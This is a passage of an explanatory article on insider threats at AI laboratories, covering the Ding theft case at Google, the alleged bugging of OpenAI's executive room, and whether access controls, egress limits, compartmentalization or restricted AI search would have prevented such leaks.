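Google took more than 19 months to discover the first upload. On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files, this time from China and to a second personal account. Google noticed and questioned him. He said he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and on December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier 1,000 files, and he kept his network access.

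He resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his own company. Google suspended his access, searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023 only after learning this. Evidence at the trial showed that he had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He therefore downloaded them after signing the statement.

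In January 2026, the jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On August 20, the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit China's government. He upheld the theft convictions, each of which carries up to 10 years in prison, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The court had scheduled sentencing for September 1. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

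Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge considered Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That should worry other companies, since a more careful thief might have avoided the mistakes that exposed him.

### Which access rule would have stopped Ding

Ding wrote software for GPUs, but he also took specifications of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and of Google's network cards. A role limited to GPU software could have kept him from accessing those specifications. Google could reasonably reply that people who write software for a data centre need to understand its hardware.

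Project-based access would similarly have limited Ding to the files of his current projects and kept him out of neighbouring teams' files. He could still have copied the files about the data-centre software, because it was his own long-term work. An expiry date on his access would not have prevented this, since he needed those files throughout.

An egress limit designed for weights would not have stopped Ding's theft. According to trial evidence, he stole more than 2,000 pages. If each page took up 100 kilobytes, 2,000 would total 200 megabytes, which would pass through a limit of 1 megabyte per second in under four minutes. Ding had almost a year, and could have moved them in about three weeks even at 400 kilobytes an hour, the strict limit in RAND's example.

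A rule restricting where files could be uploaded would have been more promising, but a list of permitted addresses might still have let Ding's uploads through because he used Google's own cloud service. A mandatory label that followed the text from the original file into the note and the PDF would have blocked the upload, but only if every program on the laptop preserved the label, which ordinary laptops don't ensure.

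Requiring a second person's approval to open documents is impractical. If each of the example laboratory's 60 employees opened 20 documents a day, approvers would face about 300,000 requests a year. They would also have had little reason to refuse Ding, whose requests matched his job.

Google could have limited the damage by searching its logs on December 8. One unauthorized upload was a good reason to look for others and to suspend the employee's access during the search. The files had already been outside the company for months, so changing his permissions could not have recovered them, but investigators might have reached his accounts before he downloaded the files to his own computer.

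The case also shows that attributes can be falsified. Google compared the locations of employees' logins and badge scans to detect suspicious activity. While Ding was in China in December 2023, he had a colleague scan his badge at his American office on three days. An access rule requiring employees to be in the building would have relied on the same false record.

### OpenAI's shared code repository

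OpenAI staff raised concerns about broad access years before anyone was charged. Reuters reported, based on five people familiar with the company's practices, that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

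OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository does not contain all of its code or critical details of its models, including the weights. OpenAI and one of the five people said the company had restricted access to sensitive research. In August, an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, another sign that its leaders saw room for improvement.

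Both accounts can be true. Storing the weights separately, as OpenAI also does on its research clusters, prevents someone with access to the code from copying a finished model. But the employees were worried about technical details of how OpenAI builds its models, and a competitor could learn a lot from those without obtaining a checkpoint.

### The October arrest

Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. On October 9, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarizes the Justice Department's announcement, adds that he had no authority to enter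 the room or join meetings there. OpenAI said it had reported the device to the FBI and dismissed him, according to Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*.

Prosecutors say the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's headquarters used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to work out who was likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. They also say he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company. Investigators later found dozens of recordings of meetings and AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

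Alfozan's defence disputes how much this proves. In its request for his release, it wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors answered that their investigation was unfinished. On November 24 a judge granted him release on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that a hearing was due on December 3.

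Researchers see the OpenAI bugging case as a reason for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026). Such controls would help with only some of the alleged acts. The table includes two that prosecutors described in November, uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential files, as reported in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026).

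| Alleged act | Access decision that might have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Finding documents about executives' travel | Project-based access, limited to the people who arrange or join the trips |
| Looking up meeting rooms and calendars | Hiding executives' calendars; employees still need to find rooms |
| Uploading files to Dropbox | A flow rule that blocks personal storage sites |
| Photographing confidential files | Narrower roles, but only for files he did not need for his work |
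| Recording meetings | None of the systems that control files |

Server permissions don't prevent a hidden recorder from capturing a conversation. Requiring a second approval wouldn't have helped either, because planting a bug doesn't involve an access request. A locked door might have kept out someone with no authority to enter the room, but it would not stop a person who belongs in the meeting from recording it on a phone. To prevent that, a company has to rely on searches for devices, rules about phones and some trust in its staff.

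### AI search and broad read access

An internal AI search tool typically finds passages that match an employee's question, leaves out those from documents the employee isn't allowed to open, and has a language model write an answer from the rest. Giving the tool the employee's own permissions is the right basic design, because a tool with access to everything could reveal documents that the employee has no right to read.

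But inherited permissions are only as narrow as the company has made them. Suppose all 60 employees of the example laboratory can read a shared collection of 40,000 documents, each about two pages long. At two minutes per document, Maya would need about 33 working weeks to read it all, so she reads only the few hundred documents she knows about. An AI agent with the same permissions could process the whole collection for less than $200 at RAND's 2024 price for running a model, which would let her use all the access she already has.

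The five people who spoke to Reuters said that OpenAI's shared repository was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some attackers in the past, but that AI agents can now sift through it. A company that relied on such obscurity loses that protection even if its access rules stay the same.

Documents that are harmless separately can also reveal sensitive information when combined. For example, a calendar, a list of rooms and a travel plan may together show where certain executives will meet a foreign minister. An access system checks each document separately and allows all three. Information-flow labels don't solve this, because an answer drawn from three documents labeled internal is also labeled internal, even if it is more sensitive than any of them.

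The laboratory could leave its most sensitive folders out of the search index, so that people who need them must open them directly. It could also limit search results to an employee's current projects by default and let the employee request wider results by giving a reason. Before turning the tool on, someone should use an ordinary account to ask it a few hostile questions, such as "Which unreleased methods make our training cheaper?", and close off any folders the tool should not have used.

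AI search also gives investigators better evidence. In a log, opening 50 documents might look like ordinary work, but a written question often reveals what the person was looking for. Prosecutors cite such queries in the OpenAI case. To prevent harm, though, the security team would have to notice a suspicious question soon after someone asks it. Employees may also stop using the tool for honest work if they think colleagues read every query.

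### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

In July 2026, RAND extended its framework for weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A competitor who stole a year's worth of these improvements could therefore reach the same performance with roughly a third of the computing power.

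The report identifies 44 ways for an attacker to obtain insights, in nine categories. Many don't involve hacking. Experts considered recruiting or deceiving employees highly feasible for every type of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Employees can also reveal a method by accident in a conference talk or casual conversation.

| | Weights | Insights |
|---|---|---|
| Where they are | Storage and the machines that run the model | Code, documents, messages, laptops and people's memories |
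| How much a thief needs | Most of a very large file | Sometimes a few lines of code or a short conversation |
| Who needs direct access | Mainly programs | The researchers who develop and use the method |
| When an employee leaves | The company can withdraw access | The employee still remembers |

Egress limits protect training methods less well than weights because a description of the methods is so much smaller. A two-page account of how the team trained the flagship model is only about 6 kilobytes of text, so even at 400 kilobytes an hour it could be sent out in less than a minute. A company that cares mostly about its methods still needs to protect its weights, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.

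The five proposed security levels for insights each correspond to a class of attacker, like the levels for weights. The two lowest consist mostly of ordinary good practice, including access based on need. Level 3 adds formal information classification, separate network segments and a programme to detect insider threats. Levels 4 and 5 could require isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, intensive vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel, remote work and communication. Some of these measures might need government help.

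A company can choose different levels for its weights and its insights. If it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights, it could aim for level 4 for the weights and level 2 for the insights. The framework describes what each level would probably require, and the company decides what is worth protecting.

From level 2 upwards, the main principle is compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. In the example laboratory, any of the 60 employees could currently reveal the methods of all 12 projects. If each person could see only two projects, about ten people would know each project's methods, and one disloyal employee could reveal the methods of at most two projects. Restricting access in this way did not stop Ding, who took information that Google had already limited to people with related duties.

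### The case for openness inside a laboratory

Researchers build on one another's work and can't always predict whose work they will need. If Maya can read the post-training team's notes, she may learn that an experiment she is planning has already failed. A shared repository also lets an engineer fix a bug once for every project that uses the code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that strong protection would substantially restrict ordinary research. They expect it to reduce productivity more than protecting weights would, because the restrictions would affect conversations and documents, not only one kind of file.

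Openness can also make a laboratory safer, because someone outside a project may notice a flaw in its tests or object to what it is building. Strict compartments would hide the project from most people who might object, so a laboratory that uses them should give its safety staff access across projects. That access would make those employees especially valuable targets for a spy.

The most common argument for broad access is speed. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, described the priorities of AI leaders by writing that in such a tense competition they "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even when the threat comes from America's greatest adversaries. This explains why a company might keep access broad, but it doesn't show that doing so is wise, since a competitor that steals the results also benefits from the speed.

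As a rough calculation, if compartments slowed the laboratory's research by 10%, it would lose 1.2 months of progress a year. If a major leak gave a competitor 12 months of progress, and the laboratory considered that gain as bad as an equal loss of its own, the compartments would be worthwhile only if they reduced the yearly risk of such a leak by more than 10 percentage points. That is a large reduction to expect from rules that a determined insider can partly evade by remembering what he reads. The answer changes if the restriction covers only a few methods, because the slowdown might then be 1% while most of the protection remains.

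The laboratory could therefore keep most code and research notes open to all 60 employees, and let only the people working on the few methods that give it a real lead see those methods. OpenAI describes a similar division between its shared repository and its separate ones. Someone would have to decide which methods to restrict and lift the restrictions once competitors have published the same ideas, or the list of restricted methods would grow until researchers started to work around it.
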